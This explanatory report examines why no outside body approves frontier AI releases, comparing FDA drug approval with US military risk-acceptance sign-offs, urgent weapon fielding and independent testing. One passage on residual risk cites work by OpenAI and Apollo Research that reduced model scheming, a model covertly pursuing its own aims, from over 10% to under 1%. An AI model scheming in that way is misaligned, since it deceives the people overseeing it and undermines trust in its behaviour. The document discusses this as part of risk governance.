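# The absence of an external approving authority for frontier AI releases

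## What it means to accept the remaining risk, and how to recognise an approving authority

An approving authority is an outside body whose consent a product's maker needs before release, and which can withhold that consent. Drug companies in the United States need the consent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and aircraft manufacturers need that of an aviation regulator. As of December 2026, no statute in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union requires anyone outside the developer to approve the release of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time), or to take responsibility for the risk that remains once the developer's safeguards are in place. The US government blocked one company's models in 2026 and restricted another's, but denied that it approves releases. Some prominent researchers want a formal approver. Geoffrey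 Hinton, a computer scientist whose work helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval process in October 2026, according to Shibu (2026), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*.

### Residual risk and risk acceptance

Safeguards rarely remove a danger completely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of a nuclear plant, which cannot run without some chance, however small, of a radiological spill. Engineers call the risk that is left residual risk. ISO 31073, the international vocabulary of risk management, defines it as "risk remaining after risk treatment" (reproduced in Bureau of Indian Standards, *Risk Management — Vocabulary*, 2022). Treatment means any step that modifies the risk, such as removing its source or making harm less likely. One version of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's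 glossary entry *residual risk* adds that someone must have "documented and performed" the responses to the risk, so a safeguard that a developer promises for next month does not reduce the residual risk of a model it releases today.

ISO 31073 also notes that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk". Whoever accepts the residual risk of an AI model therefore accepts hazards that nobody found as well as those that tests measured. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research used a new training method to cut the rate of scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own) from over 10% to under 1%. The remaining scheming may then be part of the measured risk that the developer accepts.

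Risk acceptance, in the ISO vocabulary, is an "informed decision to take a particular risk". Whoever accepts the risk must therefore have seen the test results, and must accept a specific risk rather than "AI risk" in general. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places this decision at the end of a loop. The organisation compares its estimate of the risk with criteria it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. Once the risk is acceptable, it can go ahead with release. British safety regulation has a well-known rule for when to stop, which is that the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that this lets the person responsible go ahead when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

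US federal practice for computer systems requires a written record and a decision-maker with a particular standing, neither of which the ISO definition requires. NIST's *authorizing official* entry describes a senior figure who can "formally assume responsibility" for running a system whose risk is low enough to accept. Under the current rule, which CSF Tools' *CA-6* page reprints, that official must authorise the system before it starts operating. Under an older version, in Tenable's *Security Authorization*, the official signs a decision document to "explicitly accept the risk". The term "risk acceptance" needs this stricter federal meaning when the question is who answers for a release. In this sense, a risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone entitled to make it, to go ahead with a stated residual risk. The acceptor is the named person or body that makes the decision and answers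 for it.

It also matters who bears the risk being accepted. ISO 31073 concerns risks "faced by organizations", such as a company's risk of losing its own money on a product. But when a developer releases a model with some remaining chance of helping an attacker break into a hospital's computers, most of the potential harm is to people who had no part in the decision. Under the NIST definitions, the risks that an authorizing official takes responsibility for include those to "individuals, other organizations, and the Nation".

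### Frontier models and the ways of releasing them

The word "frontier" has no fixed boundary. Feakins and colleagues quote a definition that covers models which "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the set of frontier models changes whenever a stronger one appears. Laws need a firmer definition and each sets its own, so a model can fall under one law but not another. Officials have found the term hard to define. In late July 2026, the White House was reportedly close to a final framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed two open questions among others: what "frontier model" meant and whether the review was truly voluntary.

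Releasing a model means making it available outside the developer. A developer may give access to a few selected partners, open the model to anyone who signs up while keeping it on the developer's own computers, or publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The developer can later change or switch off a model that it hosts, but it cannot recall copies of weights that strangers have saved.

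Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers' own staff often use the most advanced systems before release, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on this internal use than about external releases. Internal use is not release in the sense used here, but a regulator could require approval for it too. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) suggests that a developer file a fingerprint of each model version with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using that version for anything except safety tests. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) separates three other points at which a government could require permission: training, the release of weights, and API access. A model can pass through several of these stages months apart, so the answer to "who approved it?" may differ for each.

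### Testing, approving, stopping and paying

People often confuse four roles around a risky product: testing it, approving it, having the power to stop it later, and paying for the harm it does. Standards bodies already separate some of these roles. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment* lists testing and certification as separate functions that a first, second or third party may perform (roughly the supplier, the customer, or someone independent of both).

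Drug approval shows all four. The company tests the drug in laboratory, animal and human trials and sends the results to the FDA, which "doesn't actually test drugs itself", according to its *Development & Approval Process* page. The FDA decides whether to approve the drug, and under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may put a new drug on the interstate market without an approval in effect. The FDA can later stop a drug by withdrawing its approval when new evidence shows that it is unsafe, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend an approval at once if there is an imminent hazard to public health. The company may still have to pay for harm caused by an approved drug. Diana Levine sued the drug maker Wyeth in Vermont for negligence and failure to warn, and a jury awarded her more than $6 million although the FDA had approved the drug's label. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme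 Court Says Plaintiffs Can Sue Drug Manufacturers* (2009) reports that the US Supreme Court upheld the award, holding that FDA approval of a label does not relieve a manufacturer of potential liability unless state and federal requirements directly conflict.

The body that approves a release need not run the tests, and its approval need not change who pays for any harm. A laboratory can test an AI model thoroughly without having any say over its release, and a regulator that had no power to prevent a release can still fine the developer heavily for it. Insurance changes who bears the financial loss. Ziosi and colleagues leave such risk transfer out of their account of mitigation because it does not itself reduce harm.

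### Five questions

Five questions establish whether an arrangement amounts to outside approval of a particular release.

1. Consent: must someone outside the developer consent before release?
2. Evidence: does that body see the evidence?
3. Standard: does it set or adopt the standard for "safe enough"?
4. Refusal: can it refuse or impose conditions, and enforce them?
5. Acceptor: is a named person or body on record as accepting what remains?

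For US drug approval, the answer to all five questions is yes. Removing the questions one at a time shows what an arrangement lacks when only four of the answers are yes.

If a developer doesn't need an outside body's consent to release a product, that body can still study the evidence, apply its own standard, order the product off the market and sign its name to the result, but only after the product has reached the public. Acting then may help a good deal when the developer hosts the model and can switch it off, but very little once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

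Consent also comes in weaker and stronger forms, and US drug law contains both. A company needs an order approving a drug before it can sell it, but it may begin a clinical trial 30 days after submitting its data unless the government imposes a "clinical hold". The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* describes the company as having to seek and receive approval for trials too, but the statute requires only that the government not object. A waiting period with a veto gives the outside body a real chance to refuse, but does not require anyone to approve.

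However much power an approving body has, it can only endorse the developer's summary if it never sees the evidence. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a term Feakins and colleagues use for safety documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Drug law guards against this by requiring full reports of the company's investigations, a description of its manufacturing methods, and samples if the government asks for them. Insufficient information to show whether the drug is safe is itself a ground for refusal. With AI, even full access may not provide enough evidence. Some developers now write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a given setting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Approval based on evidence therefore shows that the body examined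 the evidence, but not that there was enough of it.

An outside body that inspects everything and can block a release is still not an approving authority if it measures the developer only against a threshold the developer wrote. The developer has then already decided how much risk the public should bear, and the outside body only checks that the company kept to its own rule. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds in safety frameworks, their published policies on which dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a set level of capability. They also find that some companies treat reaching such a level as a reason to halt release or development, while others treat it as a reason to strengthen safeguards, and that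 many include no margin for error in the tests.

An approving authority can adopt its standard from a statute or a technical body, provided that the developer cannot rewrite it. The FDA applies grounds for refusal that Congress wrote, and judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its known and potential risks for the intended patients. It may accept risks in a drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment that it would reject in a drug for a milder disease. The agency acknowledges that it and a drug maker can reach different conclusions from the same data, and when they do, the FDA's judgment decides whether the drug goes on sale. A general-purpose model has no single intended group of users whose benefits can be weighed, so a standard for such a model has to specify which uses it covers.

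An outside body that cannot refuse a release is only an adviser, because the developer may follow its advice but can also ignore it and release the model. A body with the power to refuse can also set conditions on its approval. The FDA, for example, approves the wording of a drug's label and can require a further programme for managing the drug's risks. A body still has this power if its refusals can be appealed. A company that the FDA turns down has 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals, but the refusal stays in force during the appeal unless the court orders otherwise, and the court must accept the government's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

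The last question is who takes responsibility for the remaining risk. Suppose a process requires consent and evidence, applies a standard and has enforcement powers, but approval happens by default when a deadline passes or no committee member objects. After an accident, nobody could establish which dangers anyone had known about and judged tolerable. Drug approval leaves a written record. For generic drugs, the Code of Federal Regulations provides that approval takes effect on the date of the FDA's approval letter, unless the letter sets a later date. The label that the agency approves describes the known risks. The drug statute also makes one office responsible for its most urgent decision, the immediate suspension of an approval. Only the Secretary of Health and Human Services, or the acting Secretary, may make that decision, and neither may delegate it.

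A record can still be too narrow. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers' safety frameworks tend to judge risks one at a time and often don't state how they add up. An official who signs for a model's cyber risk has not accepted its biological risk, or the two combined. The official is accountable for the decision, and may have to explain it to a legislature or lose their post over it. But signing does not make the official liable for damages, as Wyeth's experience with its approved label showed.

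### Outside whom?

"External" can mean outside the organisation that built the product, outside the group that uses it, or both. The official who authorises a federal computer system is outside the contractor that built it, but works for the government that will use it. Tenable's older text calls the authorisation "an inherently federal responsibility". The FDA is outside both the drug company and the patient. A safety committee within an AI company is outside the company's customers but inside the builder, so it does not count as external under the consent question, even if its members are independent-minded.

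Distance from the user has a drawback, because the approving official accepts risks that other people will bear. In the US military, officials accept the risks of new weapons on behalf of the troops who will operate them. The military's system safety standard therefore requires a representative of the users to concur formally before anyone accepts a "Serious" or "High" risk, the two upper categories, according to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. Air Force slides for the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2015) explain that the users are exposed to the risk, not the people who buy the equipment.

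Frontier AI also puts at risk people who neither build the model nor use it, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers an attacker breaks into with a model's help. Neither the developer nor its customers can consent for them. A government department that examines a model and authorises its own staff to use it may well satisfy all five questions for that use, with a named official on record, but its decision does not approve the model's release to anyone else.

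## How the US military names the person who accepts a weapon's risk

When the US military buys a weapon from a contractor, a government official, not the contractor, decides whether it is safe enough to give to troops. That official must sign for the danger that remains, and the greater the danger, the more senior the official must be. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E, gives the method for rating the danger. The department's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a separate order on engineering, lists the officials who sign. The department now calls itself the Department of War.

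The standard dates back to 1969. Its latest issue is Change 1 of 27 September 2023, according to the document history in GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1996). Change 1 added harm to civilians to the standard's concerns, as Hales (2023) explained in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. It followed a departmental action plan that called for safety reviews to cover features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch. None of the changes Hales lists alters the risk tables.

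The department has considered replacing the standard. A working group identified 31 non-government standards as candidates and found only one that might be suitable. Hales reports that the group rejected it partly because it did not require anyone to obtain approval before exposing people to a system's hazards. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the existing standard, and that a new edition, 882F, would follow if the department approved a revision. GlobalSpec's history does not list 882F, so 882E with Change 1 remains the text to use.

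### Rating the hazard

The Department of Defense standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury, illness, damage or environmental harm. A missile hitting a vehicle on its own side is a mishap. Intentional harm falls outside the definition, so the method does not carry over directly to AI models, where much of the concern is about deliberate misuse.

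Engineers look for hazards in a system's hardware and software, in how people operate it and in where they will use it, from design to disposal. They enter each hazard in a tracking system that both the contractor and the government can open. The entry holds the first risk rating, the safeguards chosen, proof that they work and, eventually, the acceptance of the remaining risk. The government also receives rights to the data, so it need not rely on the contractor's summary.

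The engineers then rate how bad the mishap could be. A hazard belongs in a category if it could cause any one of the outcomes in that category's row.

| Severity | People | Environment | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
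| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

The top category, Catastrophic, has no upper limit, so it includes both a hazard that could kill one soldier and one that could kill thousands of people. This works for a vehicle or a missile, but anyone who borrowed the table for frontier AI would need to add categories above Catastrophic.

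The standard describes the levels of mishap probability in words and gives example figures in an appendix as guidance. A program office may use other figures if it documents them.

| Probability | Over the life of one item | Example figure |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to occur often | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable (B) | Will occur several times | From 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 |
| Occasional (C) | Likely to occur sometime | From 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 |
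| Remote (D) | Unlikely, but possible | From 1 in a million to just under 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that one can assume it will not happen | Under 1 in a million |
| Eliminated (F) | Cannot occur, because the hazard is gone | None |

The Remote band is a hundred times wider than the bands above it. According to a history of the standard presented to NDIA, the committee that chose the numbers had too few levels to go down in tenfold steps, so it skipped from one in 1,000 to one in a million. The lower figure came from munitions, where it seemed "unapproachable".

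A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone never falls to Low, however rare the accident, unless the engineers eliminate the hazard itself.

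### Reducing the risk and signing for the rest

The Department of Defense standard ranks safeguards by effectiveness. The most effective is a design or material that removes the hazard. The next is a design change that makes a mishap less likely or less severe, followed by built-in devices that interrupt it, then alarms, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Where a mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical, a project should avoid relying on that last group alone. A hazard cannot be rated "Eliminated" on the basis of training or warnings.

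The engineers verify that each safeguard is in place and works, then rate the hazard again. Under the Department of Defense engineering instruction, the new rating determines who signs to accept the risk, as follows.

| Risk level | Who accepts the risk | Must the user's representative concur first? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, the head of buying for a military service or agency, or the department-wide Defense Acquisition Executive | Yes |
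| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs | Yes |
| Medium or Low | Program manager | No, but the representative takes part in the process |

The program manager also influences the risk acceptances that more senior officials sign. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), its general instruction on buying weapons, requires the program manager to decide, in consultation with the user's representative, which safety risks the project must reduce and which can be accepted. A senior official therefore signs for a risk that a subordinate has already judged tolerable.

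The user's representative is a command or agency that represents the troops who will use the weapon, and it must act at the same rank as the official who signs. It is less clear what happens if the representative objects. One set of slides for NDIA describes the representative's concurrence as a recommendation to the signing official. Under the 2015 Air Force slides for NDIA, nobody should use a weapon already in service if it has a High risk that the representative and the acquisition executive do not both agree to accept. The standard requires the representative's "formal concurrence before" the decision, which supports the stricter reading, because an official who overrode an objection would be signing without that concurrence.

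All this has to happen before the hazard reaches people, equipment or the environment. Testing exposes people as well, so a single weapon may need several acceptances, such as one for a test series and another for fielding. According to the NDIA slides, each acceptance holds only for a particular configuration and way of operating the weapon. If an accident report reveals a new hazard or shows that a known one is worse than anyone thought, the service must either obtain a new acceptance immediately or stop using the weapon, according to the same slides.

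### What the 2025 and 2026 reforms changed

On 7 November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced an overhaul of weapons buying. The Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* lists three memorandums behind it, the first of which aims to speed up the fielding of urgently needed weapons. In the reform that bears most directly on risk acceptance, program executive officers, who provide the middle signature, are becoming portfolio acquisition executives. Congress also created the new post in section 1802 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* notes.

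The Air Force changed the title of all its program executive officers to portfolio acquisition executive on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). Under that notice, staff are to treat the two titles as synonymous in the service's process guide until the policies are updated. The 2020 engineering instruction had not been updated by the middle of 2026. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the department's acquisition university, lists a second change to the general instruction on 8 April 2026 but no new version of the engineering one. The portfolio acquisition executive therefore most likely now signs for Serious risks in the Air Force, although the notice does not mention safety.

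The three levels of sign-off for accepting risk fit the new acquisition structure. According to a briefing from the Aerospace Corporation (2026), the chain of authority runs from the program manager to the portfolio acquisition executive to the service acquisition executive, with no offices or approvals in between.

The pressures on the middle official have changed more than the procedure has. The Aerospace Corporation's briefing says the new executives are accountable for what their whole portfolio delivers and can make trade-offs that "prioritize time to field". Army Times' *Pentagon wants calculated risk culture in weapons buying revamp* (2025) quotes Michael Duffey, the undersecretary in charge of acquisition, as saying that the department wanted to move from "a culture of compliance to one of calculated risk-taking". Program executive officers already had a conflict of interest because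 they had to balance risk against cost and schedule. But an official whose success depends on speed now has a stronger reason to accept a Serious risk than to pay for another year of work on it.

The reforms also left part of the definition of the user's representative out of date. For fielding decisions, the standard's 2012 text defines the representative as a command or agency designated under the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the services' former process for agreeing on what they needed. DAU records that a new process replaced it on 15 January 2026, so anyone checking a recent concurrence would need to find out which document appointed the representative.

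### Unfinished software work counts as a risk

Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick from the record of similar valves. Programs differ too much from one another for past failures to give a probability, so under the Department of Defense standard, engineers instead assess software by how much control it has.

Software falls into five categories of control. Software in the first category acts on dangerous hardware by itself, with no chance for a person or another system to intervene safely. In the second, it either controls the hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately. The third includes software whose commands somebody else must complete, with independent backups for each hazard. Software in the fourth only supplies information that an operator may use, and software in the fifth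 has no effect on safety.

The category and the severity of the possible mishap determine an index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum checks required. Index 1 requires analysis of the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. Index 2 requires all of this except the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires nothing further.

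The index measures how much work the software needs, not how dangerous it is. But when a project leaves some of that work undone, it records the gap in the tracking system as a risk: High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4. A project therefore cannot treat a lack of bad results as good news if it skipped the analysis that might have produced them. The program manager must document a choice between paying for the missing work and preparing a formal assessment so that someone can accept a risk of that level. For index 1, that person is the component acquisition executive.

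An appendix to the standard, again as guidance, suggests rating a flaw that the checks do find by how many independent barriers remain between it and an accident. If the flaw can lead directly to a death, the risk is High. If one barrier remains, either an interlock (a device that blocks an unsafe action) or a human action, the risk is Serious. With two barriers it is Medium, and with three it is Low.

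### A worked example

Suppose a contractor builds a flying munition that chooses a target and destroys itself on impact. One hazard is that it will strike a friendly vehicle. The crew could die, so the severity is Catastrophic. The contractor fires 300 munitions in realistic trials, and none attacks a friendly vehicle.

The trials don't show that the probability is zero. If the chance of a friendly strike on each firing is p, the chance of 300 clean firings is (1 − p)^300. A cautious analyst asks how large p could be before such a clean run became surprising, with a chance of only 5%. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of p = 0.0099, or just under 1%. A well-known shortcut for trials without a failure is to divide three by the number of trials, which here gives 3/300 = 1%.

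The exact figure falls in the Occasional band and the rounded one at the bottom of the Probable band, but a Catastrophic hazard is High in both. The component acquisition executive must therefore sign, after a user's representative of equal rank has concurred.

To bring the risk down to Serious by testing alone, the contractor has to get the bound below 1 in 1,000, which takes ten times as many clean trials, about 3,000 (2,995 by the exact formula). The hazard is then Remote, and the authority to sign moves down to the program executive officer or the portfolio acquisition executive, though the user's representative must still concur. A single friendly strike would raise the requirement to about 4,740 trials. For the program manager to sign alone, the bound would have to fall below one in a million, which would take about three million clean trials. Every live trial uses up a munition, so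 a contractor who wanted that rating would have to change the design or find other convincing evidence.

The choice of statistic can matter as much as the trials. The standard does not require analysts to use a 95% bound, and its appendix refers to the "actual or expected number of mishaps" over a given exposure. An analyst who used the observed rate, zero in 300, could call the hazard Improbable and the risk Medium. The program manager could then accept the risk on the same evidence that, with the 95% bound used above, required the head of acquisition to accept it. Anyone relying on such a signature should check how the program office turned its test results into a probability, which the standard requires the office to document.

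The figures also give the risk for each firing rather than for the whole stockpile. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 and the army fired 10,000 of these munitions, it should expect about ten friendly strikes. An official who accepts a hazard rated "Remote" may therefore be accepting a risk that leads to several deaths.

Under the software rule, even 3,000 clean trials would not be enough on their own. A munition that picks its own target belongs in the first control category, or in the second if an independent mechanism has time to stop it. Both categories give index 1 when the outcome is Catastrophic. If the code analysis is unfinished, the gap counts as a High risk, and the decision to accept it goes back up to the component acquisition executive.

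This would be a particular problem if the munition recognised its targets with a neural network. Such a network consists largely of numbers set in training, which nobody can inspect line by line as a programmer reads ordinary code. The 2012 text contains no special rule for such software. A service may approve alternative tables, but the appendix advises that they should require at least as much checking as the originals. On a strict reading, a learned targeting system that could kill friendly troops would stay at High until engineers agreed on what counts as a complete analysis of it. DeLuca and Vega list the office of the department's chief digital and AI officer as part of the group revising the standard.

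### Authorization to operate, and frontier models on military networks

Government computer systems need a similar signature, called an authorization to operate, in which a senior official explicitly accepts the risk of running the system. The main risk is that an attacker will steal data, tamper with it or disable the system.

In September 2025 the Department of War announced a five-phase scheme for managing cyber risk, which changes the process around that signature. *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management* (Sivesind, 2025) reports that the scheme replaces the framework the department had used for decades to secure systems before authorising them. The old framework relied on periodic checks against fixed lists of controls, while the new one uses continuous, automated monitoring. Continuous monitoring should suit AI models better, because a developer can replace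 the model behind a service at any time with a version the official has not examined.

If the department wants to run a commercial frontier model on one of its networks, the authorising official can refuse, or can allow it on conditions, for example that only certain staff use it or that it never handles certain data. Approval covers only that use. A refusal keeps the model off the network but does not stop the developer from selling it to the public, which may have begun months earlier.

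A cyber authorisation does not establish whether the model is safe as part of a weapon. The Department of Defense standard counts commercial products as software, so it also covers models bought off the shelf. How much checking a model needs depends on its job. A model that drafts routine letters has no effect on safety and needs no checking. If the same model gives a commander background information that could contribute to a fatal mistake, but nobody has to act on that information to prevent one, it gets index 3, and any unfinished checking counts as a Medium risk for the program manager to accept. If it steers a weapon with no time for anyone to intervene, it gets index 1, and the risk from unfinished checking is for the component acquisition executive to accept.

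Even index 3 calls for an analysis of the software's architecture. If a developer kept its model's architecture secret, the department could not complete that analysis, and the software rule would require a government official to accept the gap as a risk or pay to close it. The department should therefore secure access to the evidence in the purchase contract, before it comes to depend on the model.

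### The five questions applied to a weapon

For an outside contractor, the arrangement has every element of outside approval. The government must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to the hazard. Officials can see the evidence because they share the tracking system and hold rights to its data, and if they refuse, the weapon does not go to the troops. The tracking system records who accepted each risk and at what rating. The exception is weapons built by government workshops, which the standard also calls "contractors". In those cases, the builder and the person who accepts the risk may work for the same department.

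The Department of Defense writes the risk matrix, so the contractor cannot lower the standard for "safe enough". But the matrix only determines who must decide. It does not forbid any level of risk, not even a Catastrophic hazard that is Frequent. The department defines acceptable risk as risk that the proper authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". A drug regulator applies grounds for refusal that Congress wrote, whereas the acquisition executive has a rating, a recommendation and his or her own judgment. There is a case for this in war, when a dangerous weapon may still save more of its users than it harms. But the protection then depends heavily on who holds the post and what their superiors reward.

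Everyone who accepts a weapon's risk works for the department that wants the weapon. The program manager is responsible for its cost, schedule and performance, and the executives above the manager have portfolios to deliver. Three features of the process reduce the effect of this conflict of interest. Large risks go to officials who are further from the project and have more to lose from a scandal. The user's representative speaks for the people in danger. And for the largest programs, the Department of Defense engineering instruction requires an independent technical risk assessment before major milestones and production decisions. Whoever approves that assessment must be outside the program's chain of command, and the department must keep the underlying analysis in case a congressional committee asks for it. The assessors do not accept the risk, however. The official who decides whether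 the program goes ahead must consider their findings but may proceed despite them, and the pressure to do so is greatest when a service wants to field a weapon before testing is complete.

Civilians near the target have no representative. Engineers must consider dangers to the public when they look for hazards, and Change 1 wrote civilian harm into the standard explicitly, but an official needs concurrence only from those who represent the weapon's users.

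## Who signs when a weapon is fielded before testing is complete

US law and Pentagon rules let a military service give troops a weapon that has not finished testing, even one with known safety faults. An official must still decide which faults to tolerate. But under the rules for urgent cases, that official can decide with much less evidence, and a bad test result does not have to stop the weapon from being fielded.

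### From urgent need to fielded weapon

Instruction 5000.81, which the Defense Department issued in 2019, sets the general rules for weapons that can reach troops in less than two years. It covers programs that cost up to $525 million to develop and test, or $3.065 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars. The Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025) reprints the instruction word for word with the Air Force's own additions. The Defense Acquisition University's *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)* page, updated in 2026, still lists the instruction among the governing rules.

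The process starts when a service confirms that its own need is urgent, or when the Joint Staff does so for a need that cuts across the services. The service's head of acquisition then appoints a program manager and a milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program may move to its next stage. The program manager compares the possible solutions and documents their safety risks, and must also assess the risk to the commander who asked for the weapon if nothing arrives in time.

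The decision authority approves a test plan, which can be far shorter than usual. Testers still assess the weapon's performance and safety, but the program need not fix every fault they find before deployment, even a safety fault. The decision authority chooses which faults the program must fix and which risks to accept, after consulting the users and the office that confirmed the need. A memorandum records the decision to produce the weapon. The troops receive technical data listing the known hazards and the accepted risks, so they can adopt tactics that reduce the danger.

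In the Air Force's version of the urgent route, the decision authority's rank depends on the program's acquisition category, which mostly reflects cost, and not on how dangerous the hazard is. The head of acquisition decides for the largest programs. For smaller ones, a program executive officer may decide or delegate the decision to another authorised person. The decision to field a cheap weapon that could kill its own crew might therefore go to a fairly junior official. The instruction does not abolish the usual signature levels, but they are regulatory requirements, which programs are told to tailor or waive as appropriate. Anyone examining an urgent fielding should ask for the risk acceptance as well as the memorandum.

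After deployment, the program manager arranges an assessment, in the field if practical. Within a year, another official reviews the accident data and recommends scrapping the weapon, keeping it for the current conflict, or moving it into a regular program. A service that keeps it for the conflict must make and document that decision again at least every two years.

### Waiving the law on testing

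Congress has also given the Secretary of Defense a stronger power, which only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may use. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities*, one of them must determine in writing that the military urgently needs something, for example to fix a deficiency that has caused combat casualties or is likely to. The Secretary then designates a senior official to get it deployed, with the goal of awarding a contract within 15 days.

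That official may waive laws and regulations on testing, production and fielding after finding in writing that they would unnecessarily slow the work. The official may not waive laws that impose penalties, laws on the proper spending of public money, or the requirements of the statute itself. Those requirements include an operational assessment, a limited check of how the weapon performs for its current purpose, so the official cannot skip testing altogether.

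Whoever decides whether to deploy a weapon must be told about any deficiency the assessment finds. The department's procedures are not allowed to make a deficiency the determining factor, so they cannot make refusal automatic, but the decision-maker can still refuse to deploy a faulty weapon.

The department must notify Congress before the determination takes effect in some cases and within 15 days after it in others. The notice must identify the weapon, its expected cost and the source of the money. The statute does not require the notice to list known faults, so Congress may learn of an urgent purchase without learning what risk anyone accepted.

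Special Operations Command has a separate procedure that makes it clearer who accepts a deficiency. Under a 2014 law reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code, the military may deploy a deficient item only if the head of that command determines that national security makes the deficiency acceptable. The command can buy only a small initial batch this way, and the Secretary must tell Congress within 48 hours each time the procedure is used.

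The Army makes a further decision, called materiel release, before it hands equipment to soldiers. A 2002 U.S. Army memorandum allowed an interim release without the usual supporting statements if a "get-well plan" gave a timetable for finishing the safety risk assessment. An official who released equipment on that basis accepted the risk before the assessment was finished.

The Army has since rewritten its release process. The new policy covers all Army programs and gives the release decision to the portfolio acquisition executives, who also deliver the equipment, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*.

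### The independent tester

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) traces the decision to malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The President appoints the Director from civilian life with the Senate's consent. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a President who removes a Director must tell both houses of Congress why.

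For a major weapons program, realistic combat testing cannot begin until the Director approves the test plan in writing. Under the U.S. Code, the contractor's employees may not help run the required tests, except in roles they would have in combat, such as maintenance. The Director then reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether it confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary may add comments, but the defence committees in Congress must receive the report unchanged.

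The department cannot move beyond low-rate initial production, the limited early output of a new weapon, until the initial tests are complete and the committees have the report. The law does not require the report to be favourable, so the department can order full production of a weapon that the Director considers unsuitable. The Director therefore has no general veto, and neither do the government institutes that test AI models.

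The department can field a weapon before the Director reports on it. If it does, the Director must report "as soon as practicable" afterwards. In its report for fiscal 2010, DOT&E explained that these early fielding reports also go to the services and field commanders to make them aware of a system's limitations. One report that year covered the Littoral Combat Ship, a class of small warship.

The urgent instruction gives the Director somewhat more power than the statute does. For programs on DOT&E's oversight list, the decision authority needs the Director's concurrence that the weapon performs satisfactorily and is ready to deploy. That comes close to a veto, but the department wrote the rule and can rewrite it. The rule also applies only to those programs, and the office needs enough staff to follow them.

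### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" were slowing the delivery of weapons (Military Times, 2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* quotes former defence officials who said the cuts could speed up fielding but also remove a critical independent check.

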